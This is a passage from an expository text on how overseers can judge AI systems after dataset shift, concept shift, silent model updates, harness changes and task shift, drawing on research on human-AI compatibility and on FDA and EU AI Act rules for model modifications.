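The mix of patients in hospitals changed suddenly in early 2020, when hospitals cancelled planned operations and began to admit COVID-19 patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis model. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts per day, or about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. The counts don't show how many alerts were right. Alerts per patient would have risen somewhat anyway, because the patients who stayed away were mostly healthier. A hospital could have estimated that part of the increase from its old records, but those records had no outcomes for COVID-19 patients.

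### When the right answer changes

Concept shift means that the right answer for the same kind of case changes. Suppose the bank's mix stays at 90% easy and 10% hard, but the largest local employer starts laying people off. Applicants with steady salaries used to be easy to judge, and now the system gets 10% of them wrong instead of 2%. The error rate is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%.

The error rate is the same 11% as after the takeover, but this time the bank could not have calculated it from old outcomes. Every salaried applicant in its records applied when salaries were safe, so no weighting of those records can produce the new error rate. The applications look the same as before, so monitoring only the incoming data would not detect the change either. The bank needs new outcomes, which may take a long time to arrive for three-year loans.

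Part of the old record can remain valid. If the layoffs affect only salaried applicants, the 20% error rate for hard cases still holds. But the bank needs some reason to believe that the layoffs don't affect other applicants, such as knowing who worked for that employer.

The pandemic also brought concept shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because too many were spurious. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but in many patients it now came from the coronavirus. The mix of patients changed at the same time, and reweighting old records to match the new mix would not have corrected for the change in what fever indicated.

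Google Flu Trends shows how long such an error can last. The service used search queries to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspect that one cause was a change to Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, so the same number of flu searches may have indicated less flu. They also think the original model partly detected winter instead of flu, so concept shift probably explains only some of the error. Official figures came out soon after each estimate and revealed the mistake. A lender waits longer to learn whether loans are repaid, so with the same problem it would have approved two years of loans before learning nearly as much about the error.

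### An update behind an unchanged name

In August and September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, got worse answers than before, even though the models' names had not changed. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributed the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

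The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. The third affected how the system picks each word. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and other software then chooses among the most likely ones. New code for this choice exposed an old fault that sometimes removed the most likely word, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

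Customers who bought the same model from different suppliers also got different systems. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. A company using Sonnet 4 through Google could therefore have collected a track record that was accurate for its own system but wrong for one bought directly from Anthropic.

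Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its own tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy.

The share of affected requests helps to explain this. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose their error rate was 20%, compared with 5% for the rest. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.12%. Detecting that rise reliably would take more than 500,000 outcomes from each period, by the formula for comparing two error rates. With 16% misrouted, the overall rate is 7.4%, and about 1,600 outcomes from each period would be enough. An overseer who kept only the average would have had little chance of detecting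 the problem in the first three weeks, even though some users were repeatedly getting bad answers.

Developers also deliberately change models without renaming them. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat but not in its Work and Codex products, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). In an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, the new version was 68% less likely than an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, to give an answer with at least one factual error. But OpenAI did not compare the new version with the previous version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the comparison that someone with a track record for the previous version would need.

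The version people use can also depend on their plan. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, lists a change to GPT-6 on 29 October that made its answers shorter and less flattering. Free users got the new version, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the old one until they reached their message limit, after which ChatGPT could switch them to the new one. Two models can also answer within a single conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* says that answers may differ when people continue older chats, because those chats now run on newer models.

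An overseer who wants a usable track record has to save the model's name, the date, the product or supplier, and the settings with each outcome.

### The same model in different software

A harness is the software around a language model that passes information to it, stores what it has done so far, and carries out the actions it selects. If a bank changes its harness, the model's performance may change even though its weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same.

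In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

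In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize repeated the test with different settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
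| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. At low effort, it scored 98.0% in the Provider Adapter and 17.5% in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells the interface it recommends for this, so it has an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's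 own runs with Astra are consistent with that result.

People can easily credit the model with a gain that came from a change in the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. The other 37 points came with the change of harness.

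ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A bank that wants to know how well a model will do in its own software has to work out which harness, if either, that software resembles.

### Will the outcome arrive before the model leaves?

The bank can judge a decision while the same version is still in service only if the outcome takes less time to arrive than the version has left. If a version is in service for L days and outcomes take d days, the bank can judge the decisions from the first

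L − d

days in time, and none at all if d is larger than L.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT on 14 October, according to release notes collected by Releasebot, so GPT-5.5 was available there for 174 days. If outcomes took 90 days to arrive, users could have judged only the decisions from the first 84 days before the model was retired, and none if outcomes took a year.

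A model can also keep its name when its version changes. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, and the version used in ordinary chat changed 28 days later, on 6 August.

| Time until the outcome | GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT (174 days) | First version of GPT-5.6 Sol in chat (28 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Decisions from the first 167 days | Decisions from the first 21 days |
| 30 days | First 144 days | None |
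| 90 days | First 84 days | None |
| 1 year | None | None |

The column for GPT-5.5 is generous, because OpenAI changed that model too. On 28 May, 35 days after the launch, it removed a side panel for editing text and code from two versions of GPT-5.5. It also gave one of them, GPT-5.5 Instant, a new writing style that The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* describes as more natural and less reliant on long lists. Changes like these may not affect whether an answer is right, but users need new outcomes to be sure.

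An overseer who can judge 84 days of decisions may also have much less time than that to use what she learns, because the outcome of a decision made on day 84 arrives on the model's last day. Suppose a risk department collects 1,000 outcomes a month, each 90 days after the decision, and needs 2,200 of them for one side of a comparison between a 5% and a 7% error rate. It would have them on about day 157, with 17 days left.

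Users can switch to a newer version even sooner. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-5.5*. Anyone who switched immediately had stopped using GPT-5.4 before its first 90-day outcomes were available.

The bank has some control over this, because companies can often keep using a model after the public loses access to it. When OpenAI announced the retirement, Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that developers could keep using GPT-5.5 through the API, which connects a company's own software to the model. A bank that uses the API could wait for its 90-day outcomes and then apply them to the same model.

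But the bank would also be using an older model while better ones were available. Developers also have reasons to move customers to newer models. OpenAI says it will generally retire models two generations back to free computing capacity for newer ones, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. To learn about late defaults on three-year loans in time for the information to be useful, the bank would have to keep the same model for more than three years, and few general-purpose models stay available that long.

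### Is success on one task evidence about another?

Task shift happens when someone uses a system for a different task from the one its track record covers. Suppose the bank's assistant has summarised 2,000 loan applications with very few errors, and a manager now wants it to answer customers' questions about tax. The record contains no tax questions, so the bank has no relevant cases to reweight. It needs a separate reason to think that a system that summarises well can also answer tax questions correctly.

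A person who is good at one task is often good at related ones. An employee who can explain compound interest can probably calculate a monthly payment, because people tend to learn the two together. A language model learns differently, and it can have a mix of strengths that would be very odd in a person, so managers who have spent their careers judging people may expect its skills to go together when they don't.

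The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 as It Pushes Toward an AI Super App* lists results for GPT-5.5 that come mostly from OpenAI itself. They include 98.0% on simulated customer service for a telecoms company and 25.0% on GeneBench, a test of genetics research. These two figures don't prove much, because 25% on a very hard test may be better than 98% on an easy one.

GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the same foundation. People can solve every one of the games, so difficulty for people can't explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap. It scored 7.8% on the games, although OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

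OpenAI blames much of this on the harness, and its experiment partly supports that. But even with the better settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The explanation also doesn't make the old record more useful. Software that discards the model's reasoning after each step may do no harm in a puzzle the model answers in a single step, but ruin its performance in a game with hundreds of moves. The bank's harness might likewise work for summaries but not for a long exchange with a customer.

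By September 2026, Astra had solved nearly all of these games. So a gap may close within months, but people have to use the version they have, and a newer version may have other gaps.

Success on one task is better evidence of which system will do better on another task than of how often either will be wrong. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 in coding, office work, web browsing and several kinds of scientific work, so a model that does better on many tasks has a fair chance of doing better on the next one. But the bank can't infer from this whether the better model gets 2% or 30% of tax questions wrong.

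More of the record carries over when the old and new tasks share a step. If the assistant has correctly read the income from 2,000 application forms, the bank can expect it to read the income from a similar form for car insurance. Using that income for insurance is a new task, however. The outcome may also be new, since an insurer wants to predict claims and a record of predicting loan defaults contains none.

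### How much should an overseer discount an old record?

Old outcomes can still be informative after an update, because successive versions of a model usually resemble each other. They come from the same developer and often share data and methods. A bank that threw away its records after every update would have to start again each time. It could instead treat the old outcomes as a prior, an initial estimate that new outcomes gradually replace, and give them less weight than new ones.

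This works like the ideal learner in the study by Biswas and colleagues, whose starting belief counted as a certain number of past cases. If the old record is worth w cases, the estimated error rate of the new version is

(w × old error rate + new errors) / (w + new cases).

Suppose the old version made 100 errors in 2,000 cases, or 5%, and the new one has made 6 errors in its first 50. If the bank counts every old case in full, it estimates the new version's error rate at 5.2%. If it ignores the old cases, it estimates 12%, but from only 50 cases. People who disagree about the value of old records mostly disagree about w, the weight to give each old case.

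The right value depends on how much error rates typically move from one version to the next. Call this typical change t, measured as a standard deviation, and let p be the old error rate and n the number of old outcomes. Then, as a rough approximation,

w = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)/n + t²].

The first term in the square brackets is the uncertainty from the limited size of the old record. The second is the uncertainty that the update adds. Collecting more outcomes from before the update shrinks only the first term.

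| Typical change in the error rate per update | What 2,000 old outcomes are worth | What an unlimited number would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 970 new ones | 1,900 |
| 1 point | 380 | 480 |
| 2 points | 110 | 120 |
| 4 points | 29 | 30 |

With a typical change of 2 percentage points, the bank's 2,000 old outcomes are worth about 110 new ones, and its estimate for the new version is 7.2%. Even a million old outcomes would be worth only slightly more. The old record is therefore most useful in the first weeks after an update, when there are few new outcomes.

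The bank still has to justify its value of t, and version numbers are a poor guide. TNW's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes GPT-5.5 as trained from scratch, despite the small change in version number from GPT-5.4. The change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 may have been smaller. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available* relays a report that GPT-5.6 was the last OpenAI model with its architecture and initial training, which suggests that it shared them with a predecessor.

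Published test results give some idea of how large the changes are. unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) lists OpenAI's internal comparisons of GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 in chat. The score rose from 54.4% to 64.5% for web search, from 62.5% to 78.1% for following difficult instructions, and from 47.4% to 71.7% for understanding images. If changes like the one for instructions were typical, even a very long record of how well GPT-6 followed such instructions would be worth only about ten cases. Developers tend to test on prompts hard enough to show a difference, so the change on everyday requests was probably smaller. Still, the gains differ so much between tasks that a bank shouldn't apply the same discount to everything the system does.

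Most of these results also come from OpenAI itself. The independent firm Artificial Analysis tested the API version of GPT-6.2 Sol, but people in the chat use a version tuned for conversation.

The bank can get better evidence by running the new version on cases that the old one has already handled. If the outcomes are known and the new version did not train on those cases, the bank can compare the two error rates. The new version may well have trained on them if the bank retrained its credit model on its own records.

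The comparison is useful even without outcomes. Suppose both versions decide 1,000 recent applications and give the same answer in 970. As with the regulator's two algorithms, only the disagreements can make the error rates differ, so the rates are at most 3 percentage points apart. If the old version gets 5% of these applications wrong, the new one gets between 2% and 8% wrong. The bank needs only the saved applications and the old version's answers, so it can make the comparison even after the developer has withdrawn the old version. The method works best for decisions with a few fixed options. With written advice, somebody has to judge whether two differently worded answers give the same advice.

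A new version with a similar overall error rate may make different errors. Suppose the old version got 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and 40 of these were among the 100 self-employed applicants. The loan officer learned this from the outcomes, so she checks every self-employed applicant herself and corrects all 40 mistakes, which leaves 10. The new version makes only 40 mistakes, but 5 of them concern self-employed applicants and 35 concern everyone else. If she still checks only the self-employed, she corrects 5 mistakes and misses 35, so the bank makes more than three times as many wrong decisions as before, even though the system has become more accurate.

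## Do people and regulators adjust when the system changes?

The loan officer who checks every self-employed applicant has learned where the old version of the AI system fails. After an update, that knowledge can mislead her until new outcomes correct it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in teams where an AI system advises a person who makes the decisions.

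In one example, a doctor has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on those patients.

### Measuring compatibility

An update is fully compatible if the new version is right in every case that the old version got right. Updates rarely achieve this, so Bansal and colleagues use a score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

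Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases. The new version is right on 85, but only on 70 of the 80 that the old version got right. Compatibility is 70 / 80, or 87.5%. The new version has corrected 15 old errors and made 10 new ones.

That score is less impressive than it sounds. If the two versions' errors were independent, the new version would be right on about 85% of the cases the old one got right, because it is right on 85% of all cases. The lowest possible score here is 65 / 80, or 81%, which would occur if the new version corrected all 20 old errors and made 15 new ones.

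New errors do the most damage where people have stopped checking. If all 10 new errors concern self-employed applicants, whom the loan officer still checks, the officer will catch them. Bansal and colleagues also define local compatibility, which counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the system. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each one trusts, so the overall score is a practical substitute.

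### An update in the middle of a game

Bansal and colleagues built an online game to see how people cope with an update to an AI. Players sorted boxes into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. The game assigned the right answers at random, so players couldn't learn to sort the boxes themselves, but they could learn where Marvin failed. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square.

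For each box, a player could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin started out 80% accurate, so a player who always accepted would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per box on average. Players could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, its errors still followed the same rule. For others, the errors narrowed to a smaller group of boxes, such as small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third group of players, the updated Marvin made errors on boxes it had previously judged correctly.

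Compatible updates improved the players' results, but the incompatible update left players worse off than if Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn where it failed.

The game's payments show how this can happen. Suppose a player in the example of 100 cases has learned exactly which 80 answers to accept.

| What the player does | Earnings from 100 boxes |
|---|---|
| Accepts the right 80 answers before the update | $3.20 |
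| Keeps accepting the same 80 after the update, 70 of which are right | $1.20 |
| Accepts everything after the update | $1.00 |
| Learns exactly which 85 answers are now right | $3.40 |

The update can raise her earnings by only 20 cents, but it costs her $2 for every 100 boxes until she adapts. After the update, what she had learned is worth only slightly more than knowing nothing.

Players saw the result after every box, and Marvin's failures followed a simple rule based on visible features. A loan officer would wait years for outcomes and might never find such a rule, so she would probably take much longer to adapt. But unlike the players, she already knows something about her task, so she may notice that a piece of advice looks wrong.

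### Can developers make updates compatible?

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility on three real datasets. They trained an old model on 200 cases and a new one on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times. Every new model ranked cases better on average, as measured by AUC.

| Prediction | Type of model | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
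| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

The new credit models were wrong about roughly a third of the borrowers whom the old ones had judged correctly. Going from 200 cases to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates, so a bank may usually see fewer of these errors.

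Ordinary training minimises a penalty for errors and takes no account of the previous version. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies only to cases the old model got right:

total penalty = error penalty + λ × error penalty on cases the old model got right.

With λ = 2, the training penalty for an error on one of those cases is three times the penalty for the same error elsewhere. At first, raising λ made the new model more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell more steeply as compatibility neared its highest levels. Penalties that trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate.

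*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted this penalty to individual users. One test used six groups of people in the data, such as husbands and unmarried people, in place of individual users. On average, the trade-off became between 6.4% worse and 12.7% better, depending on the method, and results varied widely between groups. Personalised updates may therefore help some users and harm others.

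A company that rents a language model from its developer can't add such a penalty to the training. But if it has kept past cases with known answers, it can still calculate the compatibility score before it switches versions and warn its staff about the new errors.

Bansal and colleagues point out two difficulties with warning people about changes to a system. Developers may update it too often for experts to keep retraining, and a change may be impossible to summarise in a form people can understand. Showing the system's confidence could also help, but only if it is well calibrated.

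### Does the advertised accuracy still count?

After an update, people often have a new accuracy figure before they have any new outcomes. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how much such a figure matters once people have seen a model at work.

In the first experiment, 1,994 participants predicted the outcomes of 40 speed dates. They saw a model's prediction for each date and could then change their own. Some participants learned nothing in advance about the model's accuracy, and others learned that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They chose dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so participants saw the same advice whatever they had been told about its accuracy.

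After 20 dates, every participant saw a summary of their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80%. Participants followed the model more often when its advertised accuracy was higher, both before and after the summary, though the effect was smaller afterwards. Paying them 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

It may have been reasonable for participants to keep the advertised figure in mind, because 20 cases are few. A model that is 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer of them right about 13% of the time, and a model that is 70% accurate will get at least 16 right about 24% of the time. Only the 95% claim fits the summary badly, since a model that accurate would get 16 or fewer right less than 2% of the time.

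In a second experiment, the model was right either 100% or 55% of the time in the first half. Its advertised accuracy still affected trust after participants saw it get everything right, but had at most a very small effect after they saw it get only 55% right. A third experiment found that observed accuracy affected trust whatever the advertised accuracy was. Participants also seemed to compare the model's performance with their own, and generally trusted it more if it had done better than they had.

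So people respond to a summary of results, and poor results can largely override a vendor's claim. If the same holds across versions, people who saw the old version fail may pay little attention to a better figure for the new one. Yin and colleagues didn't change the model during the experiment, so they can't say whether people would judge a new version separately from the old one.

### Do people learn more by looking for faults?

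People who have deliberately looked for a system's faults might be better prepared when it changes. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this idea with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI system advised them and highlighted the ten words that had most influenced its advice.

Before the main task, some participants had to "debug" the system on eight reviews. They marked whether the advice was correct, adjusted misleading highlights, and then learned what they had missed. The researchers varied the order of the reviews, so that some saw the system's best output first and others saw its worst first. A control group skipped this step.

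Debugging made participants rely less on the system but did not make them better at choosing when to rely on it. They also underestimated the system's accuracy.

The eight practice cases probably contributed to this. The system was wrong on half of them, but on only a fifth of the cases in the main task. The researchers chose the lower accuracy deliberately, partly to encourage a critical attitude. The practice cases would have misled even an ideal learner who took them as typical. If she initially believed the system was 80% accurate, and gave that belief the weight of ten past cases, then seeing four right answers and four wrong ones would lower her estimate to (8 + 4) / (10 + 8), or 67%.

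A bank could make the same mistake when it introduces a new version of its system. If it trains loan officers only on the most striking errors, they may learn that the system fails but not how often. They would also need to see representative cases.

Explanations may not solve the problem either. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied how people use AI advice on cases unlike the system's training data, and let them explore explanations interactively. They found that these explanations might reinforce people's existing biases, and performance improved only to a limited extent.

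### From one success to the next

People also have to guess how a system will do on questions they have never asked it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly changes after they see its answer to another.

They illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user tries the first model and correctly decides to use it only for arithmetic. She tries the second, sees it solve an advanced problem, and decides that it can do all three. If she then asks each model equal numbers of every kind of question she trusts it with, the first answers all of them correctly and the second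 only two thirds, although the second can answer everything the first can.

Vafa and colleagues used an online survey to collect 18,972 judgements on how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tests of language models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

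For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers used early results to find pairs more likely to have an effect. They then trained a model to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For instance, a correct answer about colours did little to persuade people that an AI system could do chemistry, but a wrong one could make them doubt it.

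Next, the researchers compared these predicted beliefs with the performance of eight real models. If b is a person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

The first part rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. α reflects how serious a mistake would be. For someone who would use a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer, α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

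| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | User needs to be 90% sure | User needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when mistakes and missed opportunities mattered equally, but the worst when mistakes mattered much more. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

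The reversal is small, however, and may be due to chance. At the 99% level, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, and the scores imply that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca slightly more than a 60% chance of being right on the questions the models got wrong. The two estimates differ by about one percentage point and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is safer to conclude that people were no better at anticipating the more capable model's mistakes.

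Some of those mistakes were hard to anticipate. Llama-2 correctly tracked one football player's changes of position, then failed a nearly identical question about another player. It also worked out an economic quantity but got a basic sum wrong.

These models are now several generations old, and people have had more time to learn what language models do badly. The more recent chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest the basic difficulty remains, because students often accepted a false answer from an advisor that had been right every time before. The students were in much the same position as people using a system that has been updated without notice.

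None of these experiments replaced a real language model with its successor while people were using it. The best direct evidence that an update can harm a person's decisions is still Bansal and colleagues' 2019 game, which used a simulated AI.

### What the FDA lets manufacturers change

Regulators face the same problem as users. After they approve one version of a system, the manufacturer wants to sell the next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, traditionally requires a new submission for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress authorized it to approve predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer that includes such a plan in its original submission can later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

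The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and a revised version in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications, such as retraining the model on data from more hospitals.
- A protocol for making and testing them, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It sets the performance that the new version has to reach.
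- An impact assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of several changes.

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that detects bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining twice a year, if each new version detects at least 92% of bleeds in a set of scans it did not train on. The manufacturer can release a version that detects 93% to hospitals, and it documents the test and tells users about the change. It should not release a version that detects only 90%. Detecting tumours would be a new use outside the plan.

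The plan therefore requires evidence about the new version, but not necessarily about what happened to patients. A panel of radiologists can supply the correct answers for the test. Their judgment is a reasonable substitute for patient outcomes when the system detects bleeds that experts can see on a scan, but a much weaker one when it predicts which patients will deteriorate, because treatment may already have changed the recorded outcomes.

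A new version allowed by a device's change plan keeps the device's authorisation but has to pass its own tests. The law is stricter about competitors. A manufacturer that wants clearance because its device is similar to one with a change plan must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a later one.

The FDA has also recognised that tests before release may not be enough. On 30 September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in the real world, including which measures to use, where to find data after release, how to detect a decline, and what should trigger a response. The request was not draft guidance and imposed no duties on manufacturers. It shows that the FDA had a process for approving future updates before it had settled how to check their results in practice.

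### Modification and monitoring under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must check that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat this check, called a conformity assessment, after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

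A credit-scoring model that retrains every month can keep its original assessment if the developer planned and documented these changes in advance. If the developer replaces the model with a new design that it had not planned, and this affects the system's compliance, the system needs a new assessment. For credit scoring, the developer carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so it is also the first to judge whether its own update is substantial enough to require a new one.

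The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The data can come from the companies that use the system or from other sources. The Act does not specify that the data must include outcomes, so a provider could rely partly on complaints, expert reviews or consistency checks where outcomes are missing. It also does not specify how much weight to give results from an earlier version.

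Another of its rules may make outcomes harder to use. Companies generally have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. An employer that deletes the logs after six months can't connect a new employee's performance after a year to the recommendation that got them hired.

These duties don't yet apply. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

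| Rule | Does it require real outcomes? | Does a new version inherit old evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Not always: expert judgements can serve as the right answers | It keeps the authorisation but has to pass new tests |
| FDA request of 2025 | Leaves this open, because it only asks how to measure performance | Leaves this open |
| EU rule on substantial modification | No: it concerns compliance with the Act's requirements | Yes for planned changes; other changes may need a new assessment |
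| EU post-market monitoring | It requires performance data but does not specify outcomes | Leaves this open |

### Should updates face lighter checks?

The main argument for lighter treatment is that delay can do harm too. An old version may have known faults, or may be getting worse because the cases it handles have changed. If every correction needs a full review, developers may delay improvements to release them together, or not make them at all.

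Whether this argument succeeds depends partly on how quickly somebody would notice a bad update. Suppose a full review takes R months and would catch every harmful update. Without the review, a harmful update stays in use for D months before outcomes reveal the problem. If good updates prevent as much harm each month as bad ones cause, and a share p of updates is bad, then lighter treatment does less harm overall when

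D < R × (1 − p) / p.

If a review takes six months and one in ten updates is bad, lighter treatment is better as long as bad updates are discovered within 54 months. The limit falls to 14 months if three in ten are bad, and to six months if half are. A real review would also miss some bad updates, which strengthens the case for lighter treatment, but one bad update may do far more damage than a good one prevents.

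The argument is persuasive for software that detects bleeding, because doctors can often confirm within days whether a patient was bleeding. It is weaker for a model that predicts defaults on three-year loans, because lenders may not learn from outcomes that an update was bad until it has affected thousands of decisions.

Small changes can also add up. If a rule allows each version to be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points without breaking the rule. A regulator can prevent this by also requiring a comparison with the original version. The FDA's request for an assessment of combined effects serves a similar purpose.

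Strict treatment of changes can also discourage safer redesigns. The EU Act's high-risk duties generally do not cover systems already on the market before the duties apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider can avoid the new requirements for years by leaving an old system largely as it is, even if a redesign would make it safer.

The people who use a system may also need more than a regulator's approval when it changes. In the layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, whoever watches for drift may know that a new version has passed every test, but a doctor who uses it still needs to know which of her old habits have become dangerous.

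Neither the FDA's change plans nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to report a compatibility score. The new version that is right on 85 cases instead of 80 would pass a test of overall accuracy, and the result would not show its 10 new errors. The developer could report those errors without collecting any new outcomes.

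## How can missing outcomes be produced or estimated?

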